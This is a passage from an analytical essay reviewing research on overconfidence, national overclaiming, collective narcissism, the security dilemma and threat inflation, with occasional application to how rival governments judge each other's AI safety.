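Friedman's remedy is to weigh several explanations at once. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and some evidence had supported that explanation too. If the analysts had divided 100% probability between centrifuges, rockets and other uses, they might have given rockets more weight.

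### Two minutes of training

Before some of the surveys, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text about the overconfidence of earlier classes, with a graph of their results. The text, which officials read in about two minutes, explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who didn't see the text (lower scores are better). They had learned nothing new about military or political affairs, and 91% of the improvement came from their greater caution.

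This is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. They also took the survey right after reading the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Friedman notes that the Good Judgment Project did find training methods with lasting benefits.

A general warning against certainty would not correct a national positive illusion either, because it moves estimates towards 50%. If an official is too hopeful about his country, this would improve his 90% forecasts of good outcomes but worsen his 10% forecasts by raising them when they are already too high.

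### Intuition and written assessments

Officials put less effort into a survey than into an assessment that their government will use. Friedman says he measured their intuitions, and the evidence on written assessments is more mixed. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and found that the analysts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons from US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. A third study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

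One explanation Friedman offers for the Canadian result is that an organisation can restrain its members' intuitions, and even overcorrect them. If so, the right procedures might greatly reduce overconfidence, even though expertise alone does little. However, most security bureaucracies don't track how accurate their judgments are. US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted doing so because it might expose analysts to too much criticism. The idea of such feedback was new to every class Friedman surveyed.

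Careful assessments also don't help if leaders ignore them. According to Friedman, senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that the US military could easily stabilise the country after removing Saddam Hussein.

### Other biases in elites and the public

If experts are as overconfident as other people, that may not be unusual, because elites and the public also respond similarly in experiments on a much wider range of judgments. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers change one detail of a scenario for randomly chosen participants and measure how much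 the answers change. Of the 162 such effects Kertzer compared, only 19 (12%) differed significantly between elites and the public after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under many checks but had a serious weakness, which was that most of the experiments had little effect on anyone. Of the 139 effects they considered relevant, only 28 were statistically significant among the public and 30 among elites. If changing a scenario affects nobody, the two groups will look alike however different they are. Elites differed from the public in 43% of the cases where the public responded and 63% of the cases where elites responded.

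Those percentages are probably too high, because selecting the largest effects in one group favours experiments in which chance exaggerated the effect. That widens the apparent gap with the other group. The percentages also include differences in either direction, so they don't show that elites were less biased. Elites often seem to differ from the public, but these experiments provide little evidence that holding office makes people generally more rational.

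Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the American public in twelve rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018. In 2016 the correlation between the two was only 0.38. Once he adjusted for demographics, it was at least 0.76 in every round. He concluded that many of the gaps reflect the elite's demographic makeup more than any special knowledge.

### Does discussion remove bias?

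Leaders seldom decide alone, but consulting advisers may not correct their mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large experiments to test biases that can make conflict more likely: thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was intentional, and gambling when facing a loss. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did, whether or not the group had a hierarchy. Diverse groups were no less biased than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

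Friedman cites other research in which working in groups reduced bias, especially when members had different views. Some of this research studied forecasting teams, which find out how accurate they were. A group that mistakes an accident for an attack may never find out, which could explain why discussion helps forecasting teams but not groups judging possible attacks.

In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues found that groups initially thought an adversary was more determined to stand firm than individuals did. That is the opposite of the German government's mistake in July 1914, so discussion needn't make governments more optimistic about war. But groups also changed their minds less in response to new information, which is worrying if governments avoid wars partly by learning from what their opponents do.

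Who is in a group also matters. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), by Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two others, examined records of 2,685 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the presidents' own leanings. Replacing some of the hawks might therefore change a decision. A belief that flatters the whole country is harder to offset this way, because cabinet members usually share a nationality.

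### What a test of national bias would need

None of these studies shows that officials overrate their own country. Friedman's results show excessive certainty in general, which need not favour anyone.

A few of Friedman's questions were about national success, such as whether more than ten US soldiers would die fighting ISIS within six months and whether Iraqi forces would retake the city of Mosul. He also recorded whether each official was a US citizen, so a researcher could check whether the Americans were more hopeful than the others. But he couldn't ask about any other nationality without identifying people. The 2022 class at the NATO Defense College had 108 students from 34 countries, many of which had sent only one. Most of the non-Americans also came from US allies or partners, which often want the same outcomes as the United States. China doesn't send officials to these colleges,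 and Friedman says his findings may not apply there.

A proper test would put the same questions to many officials from each of two rival countries. Each question would need an answer that both sides accept, and researchers would have to ask it in two opposite wordings so that they didn't mistake a habit of saying yes for national bias. They could then compare the officials' estimates with what happened. Suppose 45% of the outcomes favoured the United States, but American officials had on average given such outcomes a 55% chance and Chinese officials a 35% chance. Both groups would have leaned towards their own country by ten points. If the Chinese officials had said 45%, only the Americans would have shown a bias.

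Applying this to AI would require questions with clear answers, such as whether independent testers will get a particular model to break a specified rule by a certain date. The question "Is our AI safer than theirs?" is too vague to score.

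## Do people see their own nation as better than it is?

Psychologists have looked for inflated views of the nation among ordinary citizens by using claims about a country's share of something. The shares of all countries can't add up to more than 100%, so these claims are easier to test than one like "my country is a force for good," which nobody can mark right or wrong.

In *We Made History* (2018), Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their own country had contributed. Russian students claimed 60.8%, British students 54.6% and Indian students 53.9%. American students said about 30%, which put them in the bottom half (Singal, 2018, *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*). Swiss students gave the lowest average, 11.3%. The 35 averages added up to 1,156% (a later paper gives the total as 1,027%).

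Student groups from three countries each credited their own nation with more than half of world history, so at least two of the groups were wrong. The numbers are otherwise hard to interpret. Each country's students came from a single university. The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* questions whether they thought of their answers as shares of a fixed total, and objects that the survey gave them no way to answer "don't know". Nobody knows a country's true contribution to world history, so it is unclear how large an answer must be to count as inflated.

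### Who won the Second World War?

Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019), in *Competing national memories of World War II*, surveyed 1,338 people from eight former Allied countries and three former Axis countries. People from the Allied countries estimated what percentage of the victory their own country was responsible for. Their average estimates ranged from 14% in New Zealand to 75% in Russia and added up to 309%.

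The researchers then asked the same people to divide 100% of the credit among the eight Allies and "other countries". This addresses the objection that people might not have been thinking of a fixed total. Most of them cut their own country's share sharply, but the shares people gave their own countries still added up to 191%. The table shows the three countries whose people first claimed more than half of the credit.

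| Country | Own share, asked alone | Own share, when dividing 100% | Average share from people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (rated by Russians) | 75% | 64% | 20% |
| United States | 54% | 37% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 29% | 19% |

The three figures in the middle column add up to 130%, so these countries claimed at least 30 percentage points too much in total. The sum doesn't show which of them overclaimed. If the Soviet Union did contribute 64%, the British and Americans account for the whole excess. Similarly, when both sides are optimistic before a war, their optimism doesn't show which side is mistaken.

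In this case there is some outside evidence, and it favours the Russians, who made the biggest claim. About 1.1 million Soviet soldiers died in the Battle of Stalingrad alone, compared with 416,800 American soldiers in the whole war. The British historian Richard Overy wrote that few would now dispute that the Soviet war effort did most to defeat Germany. Russians also scored highest on the survey's quiz about the war.

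Deaths are only a rough measure of a country's contribution, and the United States also sent the Soviet Union huge quantities of supplies and did much more in the Pacific. But if Overy is right, people outside both countries were mistaken to give the Americans more credit than the Soviets. Roediger and colleagues suspect that American films and television are partly responsible. So the average opinion of outsiders can be wrong, and the nation with the most flattering view of itself may be closest to the truth. Similarly, if people in one country rated their own AI as far safer than everyone else's, the size of that gap wouldn't by itself show that they were wrong.

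### Vanity, memory and bad arithmetic

People can overstate their country's share (known as overclaiming) without being vain. They may simply remember more of what their own country did, since schools teach national history more thoroughly than other countries' history. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Similarly, when husbands and wives each estimate their share of chores such as emptying the dishwasher, the two shares tend to add up to more than 100%.

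The second question in the war survey supports this explanation. Once people saw a list of the other Allies, the average claim fell from 40% to 25%.

Many people are also bad at estimating small percentages. In another survey, Americans estimated how much of US history was due to the state they grew up in. The question reminded them that there are 50 states, but Virginians still claimed 41%, and even Iowans, who gave the lowest estimate, claimed 9%. The states' estimates added up to 907%. Taking a history quiz first didn't lower people's estimates, according to *Is America a narcissistic country?* from Washington University in St. Louis.

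Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, however. When people from other countries rated the eight Allied countries on the same scale, their average ratings added up to 87%, compared with 191% when people rated their own country. If everyone were just bad with percentages, the two totals wouldn't differ so much. The remaining explanations are memory and vanity, which are much harder to separate.

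In *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy*, Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues (2024) tried to separate some of these causes among people from 12 US states. People who were better with numbers claimed less for their home state, while those who believed that others undervalued their group claimed more. The researchers concluded that several causes probably operate at once. In the 35-country survey, national pride and loyalty explained only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

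Thinking one's country important is also different from thinking it good. When people from the three Axis countries estimated their own country's share of the Axis war effort, the estimates added up to 140%, with Germans alone claiming 64%. It seems unlikely that they were boasting about their country's virtue. Roediger and colleagues suggest that the total might have been below 100% if people had been asked about responsibility for losing. That would be a useful experiment, because people who overclaim only because of what they remember should overclaim blame as well as credit.

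### Collective narcissism

Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others do not give it the recognition it deserves. The term goes back to Theodor Adorno and Erich Fromm, social theorists who drew on psychoanalysis. They thought people who got little self-worth from their own lives might compensate by idealising their group. In 2009, Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and three colleagues published the Collective Narcissism Scale, which let psychologists measure the belief.

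In *Collective Narcissism*, Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019) explain that the collective narcissism scale adapts questionnaires about narcissistic individuals by changing "me" to "my group". Its items include "I insist upon my group getting the respect that is due to it" and, in the version for Portugal, "The Portuguese deserve special treatment." People rate their agreement, often from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped the psychoanalytic theory and treat collective narcissism as a belief that individuals hold to different degrees, without claiming that a nation can itself be narcissistic.

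Psychologists contrast collective narcissism with in-group satisfaction, which means being content to belong to a group without demanding that others recognise it. A typical questionnaire item for in-group satisfaction is "I'm glad to be Portuguese." Nationalists want their country to dominate others, whereas collective narcissists want others to acknowledge how special it is.

People can claim that their country is special for almost any reason, including its military power, past suffering or defence of democracy. They can even be narcissistic about its benevolence or trustworthiness. Someone might believe that her country is uniquely fit to be trusted with powerful AI and resent foreigners who doubt it. A collective narcissism scale would measure her resentment, but not whether she was right to trust her country.

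Golec de Zavala and Dorottya Lantos describe a path from this belief to hostility in *Collective Narcissism and Its Social Consequences* (2020). People who think the world undervalues their country are quick to notice insults to it. They come to see it as constantly under threat and other countries as hostile. They then think only revenge will put things right. Collective narcissism makes their sense of threat worse, so the cycle can continue. If this is correct, a flattering view of one's own country and a negative view of its rivals partly share a source, although people can misread a rival's motives for other reasons too.

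### Evidence from surveys and experiments

Guerra, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2022), in *An Intergroup Approach to Collective Narcissism*, tested parts of this path in Germany, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom. In their first study, 936 people rated their agreement with statements about a threat from another European country. Greeks, for example, rated whether Germans held too many positions of power in the European Union. Participants then completed the two scales and rated how much they wanted, for example, to confront, humiliate or avoid people from the other country.

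The more threatened people felt, the higher they scored on collective narcissism (a correlation of .56). Those with higher narcissism scores also reported more hostile intentions (.41). The link between threat and narcissism was much stronger in Greece (a coefficient of .86) than in the other three countries (.51). The researchers think the austerity that followed Greece's debt crisis may explain this.

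The second study was about a different threat, the feeling that others can't tell one's country from a similar one, such as Germany from Austria. It had 484 participants (the abstract gives 434, but the four national samples add up to 484). The pattern was the same, but narcissism was less strongly linked to hostile intentions. After the researchers accounted for in-group satisfaction and threat, narcissism's coefficient was .17, compared with .41 in the first study.

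These studies can't show what causes what. People who already think their country is undervalued may see more threats as a result. The threat questions also partly measure resentment. Someone who agrees that Germans have too much power in Europe has already expressed some resentment towards them, so it isn't surprising that she reports more of it a few questions later.

Experiments address part of this problem. *A case of mistaken identity* (Guerra, Golec de Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,537 people in Portugal and Poland. Randomly chosen participants watched a short video of foreigners confusing the participants' country with an old rival. The Portuguese video included Whitney Houston greeting a Lisbon audience with "Hi Spain!", and the Polish one included Justin Bieber saying he was excited to visit Russia on his way to Warsaw. The other participants watched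 something else, such as a video about the health benefits of turmeric. The table shows how much the mix-up raised collective narcissism, in standard deviations, and how strongly collective narcissism correlated with hostility towards the rival.

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in collective narcissism | Correlation with hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal mistaken for Spain | 141 | 0.48 | .33 |
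| Portugal mistaken for Spain, repeated | 609 | 0.17 | .31 |
| Poland mistaken for Russia | 332 | 0.33 | .36 |
| Poland mistaken for Russia, repeated | 455 | 0.44 | .25 |

The rise was small but appeared every time. In the larger Portuguese experiment, for example, the average score rose from 3.88 to 4.08 on the seven-point scale. The last figure may be too high, because the averages the researchers report for that experiment imply a rise of only about 0.22. In-group satisfaction rose clearly in only one of the four experiments, so the mix-ups seem to have affected resentment more than contentment.

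Watching the mix-up had little effect on how hostile people felt. Across the four experiments, the correlation between the two was .09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in hostility. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to be more or less narcissistic, so the evidence for the second half of the path, from narcissism to hostility, is still correlational.

Hostility toward another country isn't always a mistake. The Polish participants disliked Russia much more than the Portuguese disliked Spain, and the researchers collected their answers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People who distrusted the Russian government at the time may have judged it accurately. The experiments show that an irrelevant video can slightly shift people's feelings about their own country, but not whether those people had been too suspicious of the neighbour to begin with.

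Collective narcissism may also make people less alert to danger from their own side. In *Missing a beam in thine own eye*, Baba, Cichocka and Cislak (2023) ran three experiments with 473 participants. Participants read about a compatriot who was either narcissistic about the nation, attached to it without narcissism, or not very attached to it. They then judged how such people would treat foreigners and each other. Participants generally expected the narcissistic compatriots to be the most hostile, but those who were highly narcissistic about the nation themselves were less likely to expect hostility from such compatriots.

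This is closer to the asymmetry belief than general pride is, because it concerns what one's own people would do to others. If it also holds for officials, those most convinced that the world underrates their country may be the worst judges of whether their government would misuse a powerful technology.

### Does the evidence depend on a statistical adjustment?

People who score high on collective narcissism also tend to be satisfied with their group. In the first of the four-country studies, the correlation between the two was .56. Researchers therefore often remove the overlap statistically, which strongly affects one of their conclusions.

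Before any adjustment, people in that study who were more satisfied with their country were slightly *more* hostile, with a correlation of .16. The link changes direction when one compares people with the same level of narcissism. With S for satisfaction, N for narcissism, H for hostile intentions and *r* for a correlation, the adjusted link between satisfaction and hostility is

(*r*(S,H) − *r*(N,H) × *r*(N,S)) ÷ (1 − *r*(N,S)²) = (0.16 − 0.41 × 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56²) ≈ −0.10

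The claim that people who are satisfied with their country are friendlier to foreigners depends on adjusting for national narcissism. It compares people who are equally narcissistic about their country but differ in how satisfied they are with it. The two feelings usually go together, so a politician who encourages national pride may well encourage both. Even with the adjustment, some earlier studies found no link between satisfaction and hostility.

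The evidence about narcissism is stronger. Narcissism's link with hostility is .41 before the adjustment and about .47 after it, by the same formula with S and N swapped. With or without the adjustment, people who think the world undervalues their country tend to be more hostile towards other countries.

### From citizens to governments

The participants in these studies were students, volunteers from social media and members of online panels. None of the studies set out to measure the beliefs of ministers, generals or the heads of AI companies, although researchers have since measured collective narcissism in an experiment about AI. Kertzer's finding that elites and the public often respond alike is only a weak reason to think the results would apply to such leaders.

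Citizens' beliefs can influence governments through elections. Golec de Zavala and colleagues link collective narcissism to support for Donald Trump in the United States and for Brexit in the United Kingdom. They also point out that leaders who want their country to dominate others may complain about a lack of respect to win over voters who feel undervalued. Those leaders may not believe the complaint themselves, in which case their speeches would be poor evidence of what they privately think of their country or its rivals.

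### Can anything reduce these biases?

Listing the other Allies worked well against overclaiming and took almost no effort. Officials could do the same by listing a rival's safety measures alongside their own before comparing them. This would help most where the bias comes from forgetting what others have done. Russians changed their answers less than anyone else, perhaps because they had better reasons for them or were more attached to them. No comparison group answered the first question twice, so part of the drop in overclaiming may have come from having a second chance to think.

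There is less evidence on collective narcissism. Golec de Zavala and colleagues report that its link with hostility weakens when people get help managing negative emotions, for instance by experiencing emotions that take them beyond themselves. Positive identification with a community also seems to weaken the link. But narcissistic people who become less hostile in these ways don't necessarily give up an inflated view of their country.

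Respect might address the belief more directly. In an earlier study that Guerra and colleagues cite, people who were put in the wrong group lost less of their loyalty when others respected the identity they had chosen. However, that study did not measure collective narcissism, and it is unclear how a government would show respect to another country's citizens without seeming to endorse their grievances.

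### Gloom about the nation's future

In *Staying Positive in a Dystopian Future*, Shrikanth and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to be gloomy about their nation's future but hopeful about their own. This fits poorly with the idea of national positive illusions, at least about the future, because people who simply extended their favourable view of themselves to their country would expect it to do well too.

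People who are gloomy about their country's future may still have an inflated view of its virtue or importance. Collective narcissism encourages this combination because it includes both a belief that the nation is great and a belief that others don't give it the recognition it deserves. Someone can think that her country is the best in the world and that it is heading for ruin because others ignore it.

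People who are gloomy about their country in general may still expect it to do well against a particular rival. A voter may believe that the economy will decline and the politicians will get worse, but still be sure that the army would win a war. Likewise, people may fear what AI will do to their own country but fear a rival's AI more. The asymmetry belief is a comparison, so people can hold it while being very pessimistic about their own country, as long as they are even more pessimistic about the other side.

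Pessimism also does not prove that people underestimate their country, since things may turn out as badly as they expect. Until researchers compare these expectations with what happens, it is safer to assume that people favour their country in some comparisons than that they are optimistic about it in general.

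## Why do a rival's intentions look worse than one's own?

The British historian Herbert Butterfield thought that two governments could end up at war even if each wanted nothing but safety. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), he argued that leaders know they mean no harm but forget that a rival can't see into their minds, so they can't understand why the other side is nervous. The political scientist John Herz had named this situation the security dilemma the year before.

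Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how two countries that want only security can come to see each other as aggressors. Suppose country A's government buys missiles because it is afraid of country B. A's leaders know their own motive and assume that B's leaders know it too. But B's leaders see only the missiles, so they buy some of their own. A's leaders think B has nothing to fear from them, so they conclude that B must be planning to attack, and they buy more. B's leaders reason the same way. Each purchase looks to the other government like further proof of aggression, although neither has changed its aims.

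Jervis gives an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that any country that thought the treaty threatened it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, the more the Soviet Union feared the alliance, the guiltier it must be.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the assumption that the rival knows it is safe. Suppose A's leaders start out thinking there is a 30% chance that B is aggressive. An aggressive B would be 90% likely to build missiles, and a peaceful but frightened B would be 80% likely to. If B builds them, the chance that it is aggressive is

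(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

The missiles are very weak evidence that B is aggressive, because B would probably have built them either way. But if A's leaders think a peaceful B would feel safe, they may put its chance of building missiles at only 10%. Using 10% instead of 80% raises their estimate of the chance that B is aggressive to 79%. After a second round of building, they would be 97% sure that B was aggressive, when they should have been 35% sure. Their arithmetic is correct, and their only mistake is about what a peaceful country would do if it feared them.

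In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Neighbours can see that a country's border fortifications make it safer without threatening anyone, but they learn little about its plans when it buys missiles that could be used for either attack or defence.

### Mirror images in the Cold War

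Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to people he met in public places. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that their picture of the United States closely resembled the American picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor, couldn't be trusted, and followed a policy close to madness. Each also thought the other's government exploited and deceived its people, and that most of them didn't really support it.

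He also described American schoolchildren who saw photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. When their teacher asked why the Russians had planted the trees, one child suggested it was to stop people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another suggested it was to make work for prisoners. The children thought Americans planted trees along roads for shade or to keep the dust down.

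Bronfenbrenner's conversations weren't a survey, and Soviet citizens who admired the United States had good reason not to tell a stranger. A bigger problem is that matching accusations needn't be equally false. The Soviet government censored the press and allowed only one candidate on the ballot, so Americans who accused the other side's government of deceiving its people were closer to the truth than Russians who did the same. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, Baroch (1982) argued that unrealistic hopes, including the "convergence myth" of the 1960s and the "detente illusion" of the 1970s, had harmed American policy towards the Soviet Union. On this view, the more dangerous error was to assume that Soviet leaders were much like American ones.

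The image of Russia as an enemy also changed. *Dismantling the Mask of Enmity*, a manual on enemy images first published in 1989 and reissued in 2003, cites a 2003 Gallup poll in which 75% of respondents said they did not consider Russia's government evil. Either people had noticed that the government was different, or they stopped thinking ill of it once it was no longer a serious rival. The poll can't show which, because the government changed and the rivalry faded at the same time.

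### Crediting one side with love and the other with hate

*Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, 2014) reports five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants rated how much each side in their conflict acted out of love for its own people and how much out of hatred for the other side. They generally said that their own side acted more out of love and the other more out of hate.

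If most Israelis say Israel fights mainly out of love for Israelis, and most Palestinians say it fights mainly out of hatred for Palestinians, one group must be wrong about Israel's main motive, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Love of one's own people also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a government can invade a neighbour to win land for them.

The bias shrank when Democrats and Republicans could earn a small payment for judging the other party accurately, which suggests that people can do better when they have a reason to try. A government has a much stronger reason to judge a rival's motives correctly, but it may not learn for decades, if ever, whether it did.

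Waytz and colleagues suggested that the bias may arise partly from what comes to mind easily. People often see members of their own group being kind to each other, but they think about the other group mostly when the two are competing. If so, seeing an unrepresentative sample of the other side's behaviour could produce the bias even in people with no wish to flatter themselves.

A later paper, *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found in two studies that people who felt more threatened rated the other side's motives as worse, but didn't rate their own side's motives any differently. The studies measured how threatened people felt rather than manipulating it, so thinking badly of the other side may have made people feel threatened.

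### Does it help to imagine the other side's view?

If the security dilemma arises because states fail to see themselves as their rivals do, the obvious remedy is to try to take the rival's perspective. According to JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a growing number of scholars and commentators recommend this, and the idea influenced the foreign policy doctrines of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States.

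In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test perspective taking as a remedy. They found that the public in both countries reasoned as the security dilemma predicts. The effect of taking the other side's perspective depended on what people already believed about the other country, and it could backfire when they thought that country threatened their identity or goals.

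Imagining someone's point of view doesn't provide any new information about it. An American who thinks China's leaders are frightened will imagine their fear and may become more sympathetic. One who thinks they want to dominate Asia will imagine their plans for doing so, and the plans may then seem more real to her. Culture adds to the difficulty, because an American official who asks what he would do in Beijing's position may learn only what an American would do there. Abbe (2026), who reviews research on how Americans and Chinese people perceive each other, warns of the risks of relying on perspective-taking.

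### The missile gap

In early 1960, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites and estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead in missiles.

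Overestimating the number of Soviet missiles doesn't alone prove threat inflation, because the evidence in 1960 was poor and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the US Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a missile build-up, consistently made higher estimates than the Army and Navy did from much the same evidence. This suggests that the Air Force's interests influenced its judgment, or at least what it chose to report.

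The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that American power makes ambitious military policies possible, and that leaders then exaggerate dangers to win support for them. If this is right, some threat inflation isn't misperception, because the leaders know they are exaggerating, though their audience may still believe them.

American estimates of Soviet missile forces erred in both directions. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s that, in the decade after the missile gap, the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. So although the missile gap is a clear example of a government exaggerating a danger, it isn't evidence that governments usually do so.

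### How a government can feel both superior and endangered

Governments that overrate their chances of winning wars also exaggerate threats. These errors are largely compatible because they concern different things. Confidence of victory is a judgment about what would happen in a war, while a threat also depends on how likely the rival is to start one and how much damage it would do. If leaders raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 2% to 20%, the losses they expect rise tenfold, however sure they are of winning.

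A flattering view of one's own country can even cause fear of a rival. A government that thinks too well of its own intentions can't explain a rival's hostility as a response to its own actions, so malice is the most obvious explanation left. In the earlier example, A's leaders arrived at 79% instead of 33% only because they couldn't imagine that a peaceful country would be afraid of them.

Leaders may also believe that they are ahead now but won't be for long. In a 1962 memorandum to Kennedy, senior defence and intelligence officials described the Soviet Union as militarily inferior in almost any war that might break out. They also warned of Soviet submarine missiles, missile defences and possible weapons in space.

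But some of the conflict is real. A government that overestimates its rival's missiles should expect to do worse in a war, which is the opposite of the error behind mutual optimism. Belief in a missile gap gave Americans a reason to build more weapons, but hardly a reason to think they could win a war easily. Governments evidently make both kinds of mistake about strength, perhaps because the officials who ask for a larger budget are often not the ones who promise a quick victory.

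The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy claims in *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) that feeling powerful itself makes people see more threats. Psychologists have found that people with power over others pay less attention to them and rely more on gut feelings and stereotypes. He argues that leaders of powerful countries do the same, and that their gut feelings about foreign countries tend to be suspicious.

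In a 2021 study, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons against them. Some also read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and would have a 90% chance of stopping its nuclear programme if it tried. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that this chance was 10%. People who imagined leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as slightly more threatening. The difference was larger among those who already thought that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

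He repeated the experiment in 2024 with 1,434 American adults and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. The table shows how much higher the powerful group scored than the weak group.

| Question | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | 0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon develop nuclear weapons too | 7 points | 0.15 |
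| Confidence that one's own assessment of the threat is correct | 10 points | 0.45 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10 points | 1.21 |

The effect on support for an attack is easy to explain without bias, because the powerful group's attack was much more likely to succeed. Pomeroy also treated willingness to take risky military action now as a sign of intuitive thinking, but someone with a 90% chance of success might favour early action after careful calculation.

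Even the ratings of the neighbour's intentions may have been reasonable. Attacking a much stronger country is close to suicidal, so a neighbour with a 10% chance of doing it must be unusually hostile or reckless, while one with the same chance of attacking a weaker country need not be. The experiment kept the chance of attack the same for everyone, so the powerful group may have had reason to infer that their neighbour was worse.

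In another experiment, Pomeroy told some randomly chosen American adults that US power had increased over the past ten years and others that it had declined. Those who read that it had increased were more likely to agree that the country faced many security threats.

His evidence about actual elites is correlational. He reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and businesspeople. Those who thought that Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening or hostile. The association held after he accounted for membership of Vladimir Putin's party and other factors. It might still arise because people who accept the Russian government's account of the world believe both that Russia is strong again and that enemies surround it.

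He also examined 300 volumes of US government documents from the Cold War, over 142 million words in all. Using a statistical model of which words tend to appear near each other, he found that words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. At a meeting in 1970, for example, President Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world while his officials worried about new Soviet missiles. But officials usually discuss their own forces because they need them against an enemy, so strength and threat would appear together in these documents even if feeling strong had no effect on how officials saw threats.

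These studies make it fairly plausible that strength fails to reassure people. The evidence that strength frightens people is weaker, and Pomeroy cites an earlier experiment in which people on the stronger side perceived less military threat. If Pomeroy is right, a government that expects a lead in AI to make its officials feel safer may be disappointed.

### When the rival really is aggressive

Yoder and Haynes apply the term "security dilemma" only to states with "mutually-benign intentions", so it doesn't cover a government that wants to conquer its neighbour. In 1938, Hitler said he only wanted to bring the Germans of the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, into Germany. A British official who knew about the security dilemma could have explained Hitler's rearmament and demands as a response to the harsh peace of 1919, and would have been disastrously wrong. Johnson's later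 account of Munich criticises Chamberlain for a similar mistake.

Jervis took this objection seriously. Concessions can calm a frightened government, but they encourage an aggressive one to ask for more. Threats can deter an aggressive government, but they confirm a frightened one's fears. A government therefore has to judge which kind of rival it faces, because always assuming the worst won't make it safe.

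A rival's intentions can look worse than one's own even when neither side is innocent. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* questions whether either China or the United States has defensive intentions. If neither does, each is right to suspect the other, and its only mistake is believing that its own intentions are defensive.

Leaders can learn more about a rival's intentions from actions that a frightened government would have no reason to take. Rearmament in the 1930s was poor evidence of Hitler's aims because a defensive Germany might have rearmed too. The occupation of Prague in March 1939 was much better evidence, since few Germans lived there and Hitler couldn't justify it as uniting the German people. An aggressive Germany was far more likely than a frightened one to take Prague, so even an observer who had trusted Hitler should have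 changed his mind. Within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland.

### Is democracy evidence of good intentions?

A rival's form of government may also be evidence of its intentions. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not; the descriptions were otherwise identical. Support for a military strike was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans, and 13 points lower among Britons, when the country was a democracy. The main reasons seemed to be that people found a democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. They didn't expect a strike on a democracy to cost more or to be more likely to fail.

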